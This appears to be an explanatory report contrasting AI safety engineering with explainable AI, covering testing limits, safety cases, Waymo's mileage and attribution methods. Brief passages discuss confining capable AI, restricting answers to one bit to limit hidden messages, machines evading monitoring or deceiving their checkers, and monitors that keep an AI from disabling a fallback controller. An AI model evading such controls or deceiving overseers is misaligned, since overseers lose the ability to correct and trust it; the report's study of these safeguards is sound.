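# AI Safety Engineering and Explainable AI: How They Differ and How They Relate

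## What the two fields set out to do, and where they came from

AI safety engineering is the work of designing, testing and operating AI systems to prevent harmful failures or limit the damage they do. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. Both fields grew quickly as machine learning moved into driving, medicine and lending. People often mention them together, but reducing harm and helping people understand a system's decisions are different goals, and either can be achieved without the other.

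Safety and explainability are different properties. Suppose a neural network detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. Its makers have tested it over millions of kilometres, including in rain and at night, and have added a radar that can apply the brake independently. The car may be very safe even though nobody can say what in an image makes the network report a pedestrian. Now suppose a hospital has a rule that nurses send home any patient under forty with chest pain. Everyone on the ward can recite the rule, but following it will kill people because some of these patients are having heart attacks.

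The hospital case suggests why the two fields often overlap. A doctor who reads the rule sees the fault at once, while a fault in the network could stay hidden until the car hits someone. Understanding a system can therefore help make it safe, but somebody still has to change the rule, and the car's makers made a lot of progress without that understanding.

### A rival to machine ethics

The phrase "AI safety engineering" comes from *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He had presented the paper at a conference in Thessaloniki in 2011, and he meant the phrase to name a new field.

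Yampolskiy criticized machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that judge right and wrong for themselves. He complained that most of its literature was debate over which moral code to install, when no code would satisfy everyone because people disagree about ethics. Copying human conduct would not help either, because people sometimes behave immorally and an exact copy would too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, later interviewed him. In MIRI's *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he proposed instead treating an AI system as a product and asking whether it meets its specification. A military drone designed this way might find possible targets by itself, but a person would decide whether to fire.

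Yampolskiy proposed confining a very capable AI to a sealed environment and releasing only information its keepers authorise. One version restricts people to "safe questions", which they could have answered without the machine. He imagines a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, equally likely to succeed and each needing three years of work, who asks the AI which to try first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years but not prevent it, and the answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy also wanted review boards, like those in medicine, to restrict research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of every kind. And he set the new field a grand challenge: a machine that designs its own successors should ideally supply, at every generation, a proof of its safety that outsiders can check.

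The expanded version, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), changes the earlier paper's argument. The earlier paper quotes with approval the economist Robin Hanson's view that it matters more that robots obey the law than that they share our values. The 2012 paper quotes the same passage but rejects it for machines far more capable than people, which could evade monitoring and resist punishment. Rules would fail on such machines for the same reason. Safety then depends on the machine's goals, which must favour people from the start and which the machine must provably keep while it redesigns itself. Yampolskiy and Fox admit that nobody knew how to do this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so a machine may be unable to prove the safety of its own successor.

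This brings back human values, and with them much of what machine ethics was about. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Yampolskiy for MIRI, similarly argued that engineering constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the day, but that a fully autonomous machine would need goals that match people's. Yampolskiy answered that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them, though he doubted he could persuade the world of this. He described safety engineering as a way to delay the problem.

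Explanation has a small part in this programme. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that people could read an engineered AI's source code to judge whether to trust it, which nobody can do with a human mind. They warn that if the machine becomes better at deceiving than people are at checking, the appearance of good intentions does more harm than good. Neural networks have since made it much harder to judge an AI by reading its code, because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers and very little on code that a person could review.

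### From superintelligence to cars and clinics

Both papers mention ordinary software only briefly, giving mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of AI that poses no threat to humanity's existence. The scope soon widened to include failures of existing systems. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, analysed reported failures and predicted that they would become more frequent and more serious. They rated the safety failures of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, as moderate, the same level as cybersecurity failures. They expected much more serious failures only from general AI.

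Meanwhile, engineers from an older tradition had begun applying their safety methods to machine learning. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in a York programme on assuring autonomous systems, describes them in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). They had long experience with technology such as assistive flight systems. They would set safety requirements for a system and then gather evidence, from testing, verification and expert knowledge, that the system met them. Ward noticed that another community was using the name "AI safety" for work on machines smarter than people, and he wrote to introduce the two communities to each other.

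Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, writes from the engineering tradition. His examples are driving and clinical diagnosis, and by safety he means freedom from unacceptable risk rather than from all risk. He worries about the opacity of neural networks for practical reasons. If a language model recommends an unsafe medicine because its training data included a manufacturer's marketing material, engineers who cannot trace the recommendation to that source will struggle to prevent the harm and to determine afterwards who should be held responsible.

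### From expert systems to explainable AI

Explainable AI is the older field. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with explicit rules. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Builders wanted explanations so that they could test their systems and win users' trust. Tracing the rules was fairly easy, but the traces were often too complex for developers to interpret, and users understood little of them because the program did not reason in a way a human expert would recognise. Researchers then began to rebuild the rules so that the steps would look familiar, but by the time they had worked out how, the boom in expert systems was effectively over.

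An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes. Rule traces are as faithful as an explanation can be, but the early ones still failed to make people understand.

With neural networks, even the trace was lost, because they contain no symbolic rules to print. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's formal start to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Explainable AI. Most of the money went to methods for explaining finished models, and Afroogh and colleagues think models simple enough to follow directly became an afterthought. DARPA's stated aim was users' trust. To a safety engineer, that aim is odd unless explanations raise trust where the system deserves it and lower it elsewhere, because people who trust a bad system more are in greater danger from it. Afroogh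 and colleagues do write about calibrating trust. DARPA had a separate programme for safety assurance, called Assured Autonomy.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also adopted in 2016, added legal pressure in the same direction. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) reports that lawyers have argued vigorously over whether and how any "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions applies to machine learning, so Afroogh and colleagues are too confident when they credit the GDPR with establishing one. Toner and Acharya suggest that the mere prospect of a duty to explain may have sped up European research, which would fit their publication counts, where the EU is a close second to the United States in interpretability.

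### What counts as an explanation

Researchers use "explanation" for quite different things, as the hospital and car examples show. The chest-pain rule needs no added explanation because it is an interpretable model, one that a person can follow directly. The usual example is a short decision tree. The pedestrian network does need an explanation, and an engineer might produce a heat map marking the pixels in the photograph that most influenced the network's answer. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after training for a model that people cannot follow. Researchers might instead look inside the network, find neurons that respond to legs or upright shapes, and work out how later layers combine these responses to report a pedestrian. This is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations to find how they produce its behaviour. This report uses "explanation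 method" for any technique that gives a person an account of why a model behaves as it does.

Authors do not use these labels consistently. Preece and colleagues found that the vocabulary varies with the speaker's job. People who build AI applications say both "explainability" and "interpretability", theorists prefer "interpretability", and those who work on fairness and accountability also say "intelligibility" and "legibility". The methods can also fit more than one category. Preece and colleagues class a heat map as transparency if it draws on the network's internal activations, but concede that the picture is produced after the fact. Mechanistic interpretability also begins after training has produced something to study, so a strict reader could class it as post-hoc explanation.

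Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI most strictly, as covering only post-hoc methods, which describe an opaque model through a second, approximate model or through estimates of which inputs mattered. They argue that if the second model matched the original completely, people would understand the original and would not need a substitute, so any such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about one decision, just as a mechanic can be right about why a car will not start without describing the whole engine. The argument does show that someone has to check whether the explanation is right.

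### What counts as AI safety

The meaning of "safety" is also disputed, and the disagreement affects funding and influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. They defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Because bias and privacy violations are harms, work against them counts as AI safety, just as work against AI-assisted terrorism does.

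Many people in the field use the term more narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote introductions, mission statements and research papers that explicitly or implicitly reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems, up to human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this narrow use gives too little attention to present harms, for no good reason. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also worry that people who doubt the predictions of extinction may come to resist all safety measures, and that researchers who work on safety for other reasons may feel they don't belong in the field.

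Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers to see what AI safety researchers work on. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, a topic far removed from human extinction. However, their method favors such papers. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of everyday machine learning. They also left out most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The review shows that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on ordinary AI safety, but not what share of the whole it makes up.

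Safety engineers have a third view, that AI safety is a branch of their own discipline, in which they identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf among those who link the two, but add that some of these writers claim only that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. They find this definition of the field too narrow. It would exclude theoretical work on why advanced AI might seek resources, and proposals to license the training of very large models. It would arguably also exclude much of Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, despite its title. Habli shows that an engineer need not be rigid about the field's boundaries. In his discipline, harm has traditionally meant physical damage, with psychological and environmental damage added later. He calls the wider list that includes discrimination and privacy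 "expansive", but he wants engineers to consider those harms systematically, whichever heading they come under.

Where explainability belongs depends on which of these views one takes. Under the Safety Conception, research qualifies by its aim, so only some explainable AI counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include most mechanistic interpretability because it seeks understanding that lets people predict and change what a model does. By contrast, a bank might tell a rejected applicant what change in income would have won her the loan. This may help her understand and contest the decision without doing anything to prevent the next bad one, so research on such explanations can fall outside safety. Work that values transparency for its own sake can also fall outside it. The test does not sort methods cleanly, because the same method might count as safety research when a developer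 uses it to find a fault but not when a bank uses it to respond to an applicant.

Someone who cares only about catastrophe would set aside the loan explanation and keep only the explainability work that might expose a deceptive model whose outward behaviour looks fine. To an engineer of Habli's kind, explainability looks more like an outside source of evidence about causes than a part of safety engineering, and the engineer will use testing or any other source if it provides better evidence.

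### Interpretability on CSET's map

Toner and Acharya, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), approached the question through publications. They used a map of science that groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them, and searched it for three areas of AI safety. Robustness is about systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances. Interpretability is about understanding the inner workings of models. Reward learning is about getting a system to learn what people want when nobody can write the goal down. They found 42 candidate clusters by keyword, then read titles and abstracts to narrow these to eight, which contained 15,197 papers in total. Two of the eight, with about a third of the papers, were about interpretability. One covered a range of techniques (3,521 papers), and the other was about extracting decision rules from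 neural networks (1,483 papers).

Toner and Acharya took their three areas of safety research from existing overviews of the field, one of them by DeepMind. Their count therefore assumed that interpretability belongs to safety, and it doesn't establish that a third of safety research is interpretability. They also searched for "interpretab" and "explainab" together, which merges the traditions that Afroogh and colleagues want to separate. The citations do show that interpretability papers form their own clusters, apart from those on robustness. This suggests a distinct research community, whether it is called interpretability or explainability. All eight clusters made up less than one percent of AI research, but the count predates today's large language models, and safety's share has risen steeply since.

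Other classifications draw the boundaries differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh group influential interpretability papers under the risk of "lack of monitoring", as one remedy among many for one kind of problem. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later defined AI safety research, for its own statistics, as work to make deployed systems do their job with minimal adverse side effects. ETO includes explainability and undesired bias but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat bias and privacy alike.

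In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) used the CSET map again to count the clusters in which AI papers used particular words. "Safety" appeared in 9,120 clusters and "explainability" in 1,802. They read this as a sign that safety is a concern across much of AI research, while explainability is a more specific area of study. "Safety" appears so widely partly because it is also an everyday word, whereas "explainability" is rarely used outside its technical sense. Their earlier work, for example, had found "safety" papers about using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets.

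## How safety engineering reduces harm

Engineers need a stricter definition of "safety" than the everyday one to decide whether a system is ready for use. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by IBM researcher Kush Varshney, defines safety as reducing the risk of harmful events and epistemic uncertainty about them. Varshney took the definition from general work on engineering and asked how well machine learning meets it.

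Under this definition, an event is harmful only if its effect on people is severe enough to pass some threshold. A streaming service that picks the wrong video compression irritates a viewer, which is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected harm when engineers know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty means that engineers lack the knowledge to determine those probabilities. A carmaker that knows its brake hoses burst once in ten million stops faces a risk, and can calculate whether a second hose is worth the money. A carmaker with no pictures of snow in its training data faces epistemic uncertainty about how its pedestrian detector will behave in winter. Varshney treats risk and epistemic uncertainty as separate, although some decision theorists would put a probability on the winter failures too. The remedies differ, because calculation won't help the second carmaker much until it collects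 pictures of snow or keeps the car out of snow.

### What training leaves out

Machine learning has a built-in way of reducing risk, because training is a search for the model with the lowest expected loss. For a model h, which turns an input X into a prediction h(X), the expected loss is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where Y is the correct answer, L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, and E is the average over all the cases the model could meet, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can calculate this average, because nobody knows how likely each case is. Developers use the average over m training examples instead:

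R̂(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

If the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on, this estimate approaches the true value as the number of examples, m, grows. The estimate can be far too low when the examples are few and the model is complex, so developers also restrict the model's complexity.

The estimate can mislead even when m is very large, in part because the data may shift. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a common case in which developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital, then install it where most patients are military veterans or live in rural areas. The training average is little help in predicting how the system will perform on these patients, and adding more examples from the university hospital will not fix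 this.

Rare inputs are a problem even without a distribution shift. Suppose one street image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, and a network misses every one of them. Its average error rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook. If the training set has no examples of a kind of input, the model's answer depends entirely on what Varshney calls inductive bias, the assumptions built into the type of model.

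The usual loss function also measures prediction error rather than the harm an error does to people. Missing a pedestrian may count the same as detecting one who isn't there. Developers can give dangerous mistakes more weight, but someone must first decide which mistakes are dangerous, and that can depend on whose interests count. In lending, for example, approving a bad loan loses the bank money, while wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant.

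Finally, R(h) is an average over an unlimited number of cases, but a clinic may use a model on only forty patients. Even the best possible model can do much worse than its average on a group that small.

Varshney sorts applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors can ruin lives and data are often scarce or unrepresentative. Type B includes choosing the top story for a web portal, where errors do little harm and developers can test on billions of clicks. He thinks minimising average loss is enough only for Type B. Driving doesn't fit neatly into either type, because a fleet can record enormous amounts of data but its errors can still kill. A later paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), treats cars and surgical robots separately and points out that they can meet so many situations that no training set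 covers even a modest share of them.

### From hazard to incident

Safety engineers begin with the harm and work back to the component. The National Academies set out the usual steps, which the automatic emergency brake from the previous section can illustrate.

Engineers first list the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. For example, a car's automatic brake might not act when someone steps into the road, or it might act for a shadow and cause the car behind to run into it. For each hazard, engineers estimate how often the harm would occur and how bad it would be, then compare the result with the tolerable risk, the level society accepts for that use. This level varies a great deal; the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Reducing one of the brake's hazards also increases the other, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer people but brakes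 for more shadows.

The engineers next turn the goal of not hitting people into safety requirements that a tester can measure. Suppose the brake must stop the car from 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop. If the network takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres, so the network must detect a pedestrian at least 16 metres away. On a wet road, where braking slows the car by only 5 metres per second every second, that distance rises to nearly 24 metres.

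Engineers usually write a specification of what a component must do, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The training examples therefore serve as the specification for a learned component, and they are always incomplete. To address this, the National Academies recommend a catalogue of scenarios, such as a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. For each scenario, designers set an accuracy target, then estimate how much data they need to reach it by training on growing amounts of data and plotting how accuracy improves. They can set much higher targets for scenarios where an error would be fatal.

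The design has to allow for the network being wrong. In the National Academies' scheme, a second detector flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a third checks that the car is still in its operating domain, the range of conditions its designers planned for. If they planned only for dry and wet roads, the brake should switch itself off in snow and warn the driver. The network's probabilities should also be accurate, so that when it reports a pedestrian with 99 percent confidence, there is one 99 times in 100. The car can then slow down when the network cannot identify an object, and gather more information about it. The extra detectors often rely on machine learning too, and they also make mistakes.

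Verification then checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need it to do. The brake might pass verification by detecting people on foot at 24 metres in every scenario, but fail validation because the labellers didn't count people in wheelchairs as pedestrians. A separate team should write the test requirements and collect the test data, since a team that forgot wheelchairs during training will probably forget them during testing.

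Explanations also come in at this stage. A network can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the data. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The National Academies want learned components to come with explanations that show engineers which part of an image led to a prediction. They also recommend changing the background to see whether the answer changes, which doesn't require looking inside the network. The two methods work well together because an explanation can suggest that snow is worth testing, and changing the background can show whether it affects the answer.

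After release, engineers monitor the system, collect examples of situations they failed to foresee, and retrain it. Suppose the car hits a woman carrying a large umbrella. Investigators would replay the recording to find out whether the fault lay in the camera, the network or the rule that triggers the brake. If the network missed her, they could edit the umbrella out of the recording and run the network again, then check how many umbrellas the training data contained. After retraining the network, they need to run the old tests as well as the new one, because retraining can change its answers on pictures without umbrellas.

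### Four strategies

Varshney lists four ways to make a system safer, borrowed from other branches of engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Interpretability matters most to inherently safe design, and engineers can apply the other three to a model that nobody understands.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen cannot burn the way a hydrogen airship can. For machine learning, Varshney recommends using interpretable models and removing inputs that do not cause the outcome. A hospital with a short decision tree could delete a branch like the chest-pain rule before any nurse followed it. These restrictions may make the model somewhat less accurate on cases that resemble the training data. Varshney accepts this loss because people can better predict how the model will behave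 when the data change.

Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining an opaque model afterwards and then repairing it does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. This classification is right, though a repair that works still prevents harm. The comparison with hydrogen also makes interpretable models look slightly safer than they are. An airship filled with helium has no hydrogen fire hazard whether or not anyone inspects it, but a readable decision tree keeps a bad branch until somebody notices and fixes it. Inherently safe design also does not always depend on understanding the model. For example, making a warehouse robot too light and slow to crush anyone removes that hazard, however opaque its software is.

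Safety reserves are margins against the unknown, like the extra load a bridge can carry beyond what its designers expect. In machine learning, developers can choose the model that does least badly in the worst case. Suppose detector A misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 9 percent at night, while detector B misses 2 percent by day and 4 percent at night. If nine in ten pedestrians appear by day, A misses 1.8 percent overall and B misses 2.2 percent, so A looks better. But suppose nobody knows how much of the driving will happen at night. Varshney writes the unknown as θ and the lowest loss achievable for a given θ as R*(θ), and he proposes minimising the largest possible value of

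R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

If A and B are the only detectors available, A's largest shortfall is 5 percentage points, on a car driven only at night, and B's is 1 point, on a car driven only by day, so the rule selects B. The calculation uses only the detectors' error rates, so it works just as well if both are opaque. Developers also need to choose a sensible range for θ, because a model designed for every conceivable condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly in the usual ones. They can apply a similar limit to the difference in risk between groups of people, which is a question of bias.

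A system with safe failure stays safe when it stops working, as a house does when a fuse blows. In machine learning, one way to do this is the reject option, where the model gives no answer and a person decides instead. Developers often trigger it when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney warns that this works only where there are plenty of training examples. Where there are few, the boundary's position is little more than a guess, so the model can appear certain about an unusual case just because it lies far from the boundary. He would always send cases with rare combinations of features to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a person cannot help when the system has only milliseconds to act, so the system must instead stop in some reasonable way. Stopping is usually reasonable for a car, but less so in the fast lane of a motorway.

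Procedural safeguards are steps people take around the system, such as training, warnings and audits. Varshney suggests software that guides inexperienced users through choosing data and setting up tests, because they can easily make mistakes in either task. He also recommends publishing the data along with the code, so that outsiders can look for hazards.

### How much testing can prove

Strategies that leave the model opaque still depend on knowing how often it fails. The obvious way to measure this is behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs alone. It can be used on any model and works well for common failures, but rare failures are much harder to measure.

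Suppose a model fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on p, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than about once in 100 trials.

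The National Academies report that safety standards call for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in some critical subsystems. If that means one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show that a subsystem meets the standard. Testing a thousand copies at once would take about 342 years. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software makes earlier test results weaker evidence.

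This problem is older than deep learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. The conclusion also covered fault-tolerant software, in which separately written programs do the same job. Two programmers can make the same mistake, so their programs may not fail independently. If they did, two programs that each failed once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Measuring how often they actually fail together would again take billions of hours.

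For cars the target is easier, because human drivers set a lower standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, and having a good chance of proving a 20 percent improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

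Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about 200 times the earlier total and nearly Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure. But Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95 percent confidence. The fleet has covered about 3 percent of the 8.8 billion miles.

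The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo did this analysis itself but publishes the data. The comparison covers ordinary streets in cities with little snow and pools years of different software versions, so it is weaker evidence about a new version or about winter driving in a city like Chicago.

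This record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, which was about proving safety before release, because Waymo accumulated its miles while carrying passengers. To decide whether a version is ready for release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use.

A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers made a different objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Kalra and Paddock calculate as if a car's mileage were the only thing known about it, but no company would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first. The contributor prefers to ask how much confidence accident-free driving adds to what engineers could already justify. This approach is more realistic and can reduce the mileage needed, but strong claims remain hard to prove. The result also depends more on that earlier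 confidence, which engineers have to get from sources other than road driving.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that because testing gives such limited assurance, engineers who want to rely on an AI for safety need to understand its inner workings or have control over them. Understanding a mechanism can cover a whole class of cases, whereas a test covers only one. If engineers could show that a network recognises people by the shape of their bodies and ignores their clothes, for example, they would not need to test it on every kind of coat. This depends on the account of the mechanism being accurate, since a convincing but false one would lead engineers to skip tests they need.

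### A safe model and the safe use of a model

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish a safe AI from the safe use of an AI, and argue that engineers often try to prove the first when they need only the second. In a car, for example, an AI might run the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a comfortable distance from the vehicle ahead, while a separate collision-avoidance system uses radar and simple rules to brake if the gap gets too small. If the AI misjudges the distance, the passengers get a jolt. Its errors are then an annoying reliability problem rather than a safety problem, so engineers need much less rigorous proof that it works.

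One proposed way to add an AI to an existing plant or vehicle is to keep the old controller and an independent safety system, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A monitor repeatedly checks the state of the plant and gives control to either the AI or the old controller. Engineers then have to prove only that the new parts cannot interfere with the safety system. They don't need an explanation of the AI, which can even keep learning while it works.

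The proof is harder without an independent safety system. Engineers must show that the monitor will return control to the old controller before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller. Whether this is possible depends largely on how quickly the danger develops. A chemical tank that warms over several minutes leaves plenty of time to switch controllers, but a car about to hit a child may not.

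The approach works best when a simple device can recognise the danger. Radar can detect an object ahead, but simple rules may not distinguish a child from a cardboard box, and braking for every box would itself be dangerous. Winther and Fredriksen's conventional alternative for keeping a car in its lane is a cable under the road that sensors can follow, which would require digging up many roads. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They also limit their argument to physical systems and leave out how people interact with the AI. When a model recommends the wrong medicine, there is no equivalent of a reactor shutdown unless a doctor or pharmacist happens to catch the mistake.

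Understanding a model also does not guarantee that the system using it is safe. The textbook chapter *Safety* (2025) warns that engineers cannot ensure safety by analysing a model alone, because harm arises when software acts on the world or people act on its output. For example, a car with worn brake pads might hit a pedestrian even if its engineers know exactly how its network detects pedestrians. The chapter advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system accordingly.

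### What existing safety methods lack

The National Academies conclude that safety engineers cannot apply their established methods to machine learning unchanged. Those methods assume a written specification for each component, so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements, and engineers cannot find gaps in its training by inspecting the network. Its error rate is also a problem. A rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but critical subsystems may have to meet a rate of 10⁻⁹. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a single wrong label need not cause a crash and a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames, but the gap is still far too wide to close by training alone.

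Mathematical proof would avoid the limits of testing, and engineers already use it on some conventional software. For neural networks, the National Academies found that proof methods worked only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than the best image-recognition models. These methods mostly prove that small changes to an image's pixels will not change the network's answer. This helps against an attacker who alters pixels too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. It helps much less with fog, which is hard to describe as a small change to each pixel.

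Some assumptions behind the tests cannot be checked in advance. Engineers can measure how well a detector notices unfamiliar objects by leaving some known objects out of training and showing them to the detector later. The result holds only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the car will encounter, and nobody can know that before release.

The National Academies also blame a division between professions. Safety engineers and machine learning researchers have different methods, standards and cultures, and they seldom talk to each other. The researchers usually evaluate a model by itself, mostly for accuracy, but safety depends on the whole system in the setting where people use it. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, and they list ten research gaps, most of which concern data, uncertainty and testing.

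Explanation is one of the ten. The National Academies compare explanations to debuggers, the tools programmers use to step through faulty code, because explanations can help engineers find and repair shortcuts a model has learned. They are also as laborious to use as debuggers. An engineer who spent five minutes studying each image's heat map would need more than 80 hours for a thousand images, which a car's cameras can record in under a minute.

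## How explanation methods work and how they can be wrong

An explanation method can make errors of its own, so an engineer who relies on one has to check the explanation as well as the model. Most methods belong to one of four families. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the input that would alter the output. Analysis of internals examines the network's calculations. Stated reasoning is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer.

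### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes a model, one input and usually a baseline to compare it with, and returns a score for each feature. If the input is a loan application, the features might be income and debt, and the user sees two numbers or a small bar chart. If the input is a photograph, the features are pixels and the user sees a heat map.

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. LIME runs the model on many variations of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, probably the best-known method, takes the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline, and divides it among the features. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint payoff among players.

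Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default, and the baseline is a typical applicant. To leave a feature out, the method replaces the applicant's value with the typical one. It then runs the model on every combination:

| Values taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income alone | 0.3 |
| Debt alone | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The effect of income depends on when it enters. It raises the risk by 0.1 if it comes first, and by 0.3 if it comes after debt. Shapley's rule takes the average over the possible orders:

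income: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.5)] = 0.2

debt: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.3)] = 0.4

The two credits sum to 0.6, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers call this property completeness. The applicant's income alone raises the risk by 0.1, and debt alone raises it by 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of the rise appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only the final credits cannot tell that the two features interact.

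The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, from 4 for two features to 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty, so the software usually uses only a sample of them. SHAP normally averages over many people in the training data instead of using one typical applicant, and a different baseline can change the credits.

The credits describe the bank's model and reveal very little about why people default. Perhaps illness leads to both debt and missed payments, and the model has learned to treat debt as a warning sign. Paying off her debt might not even make the applicant a safer borrower, if she had to sell the van she works from. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) distinguishes the model from the causal structure of the world and argues that explanations need both. He offers a proof that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient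 for answering the main questions people ask of explainable AI. The proof depends heavily on his definition, under which an answer is accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. An engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on snow to recognise bears doesn't need a true causal model of the world, because the causes she is looking for are inside the network and she can experiment on it.

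### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual method takes a model, an input and a measure of how big a change is. It then searches for the smallest change that would alter the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

Here x is the applicant, x′ is an altered version of her, d is the size of the change, f(x′) is the predicted risk for the altered version, and t is the highest risk the bank will accept. Suppose t is 0.4. Giving the applicant a typical income lowers her predicted risk only to 0.5, but giving her a typical debt lowers it to 0.3. The search might look for the smallest cut in debt that lowers the risk to 0.4, and the bank would then tell her something like "we would have approved you with £6,000 less debt".

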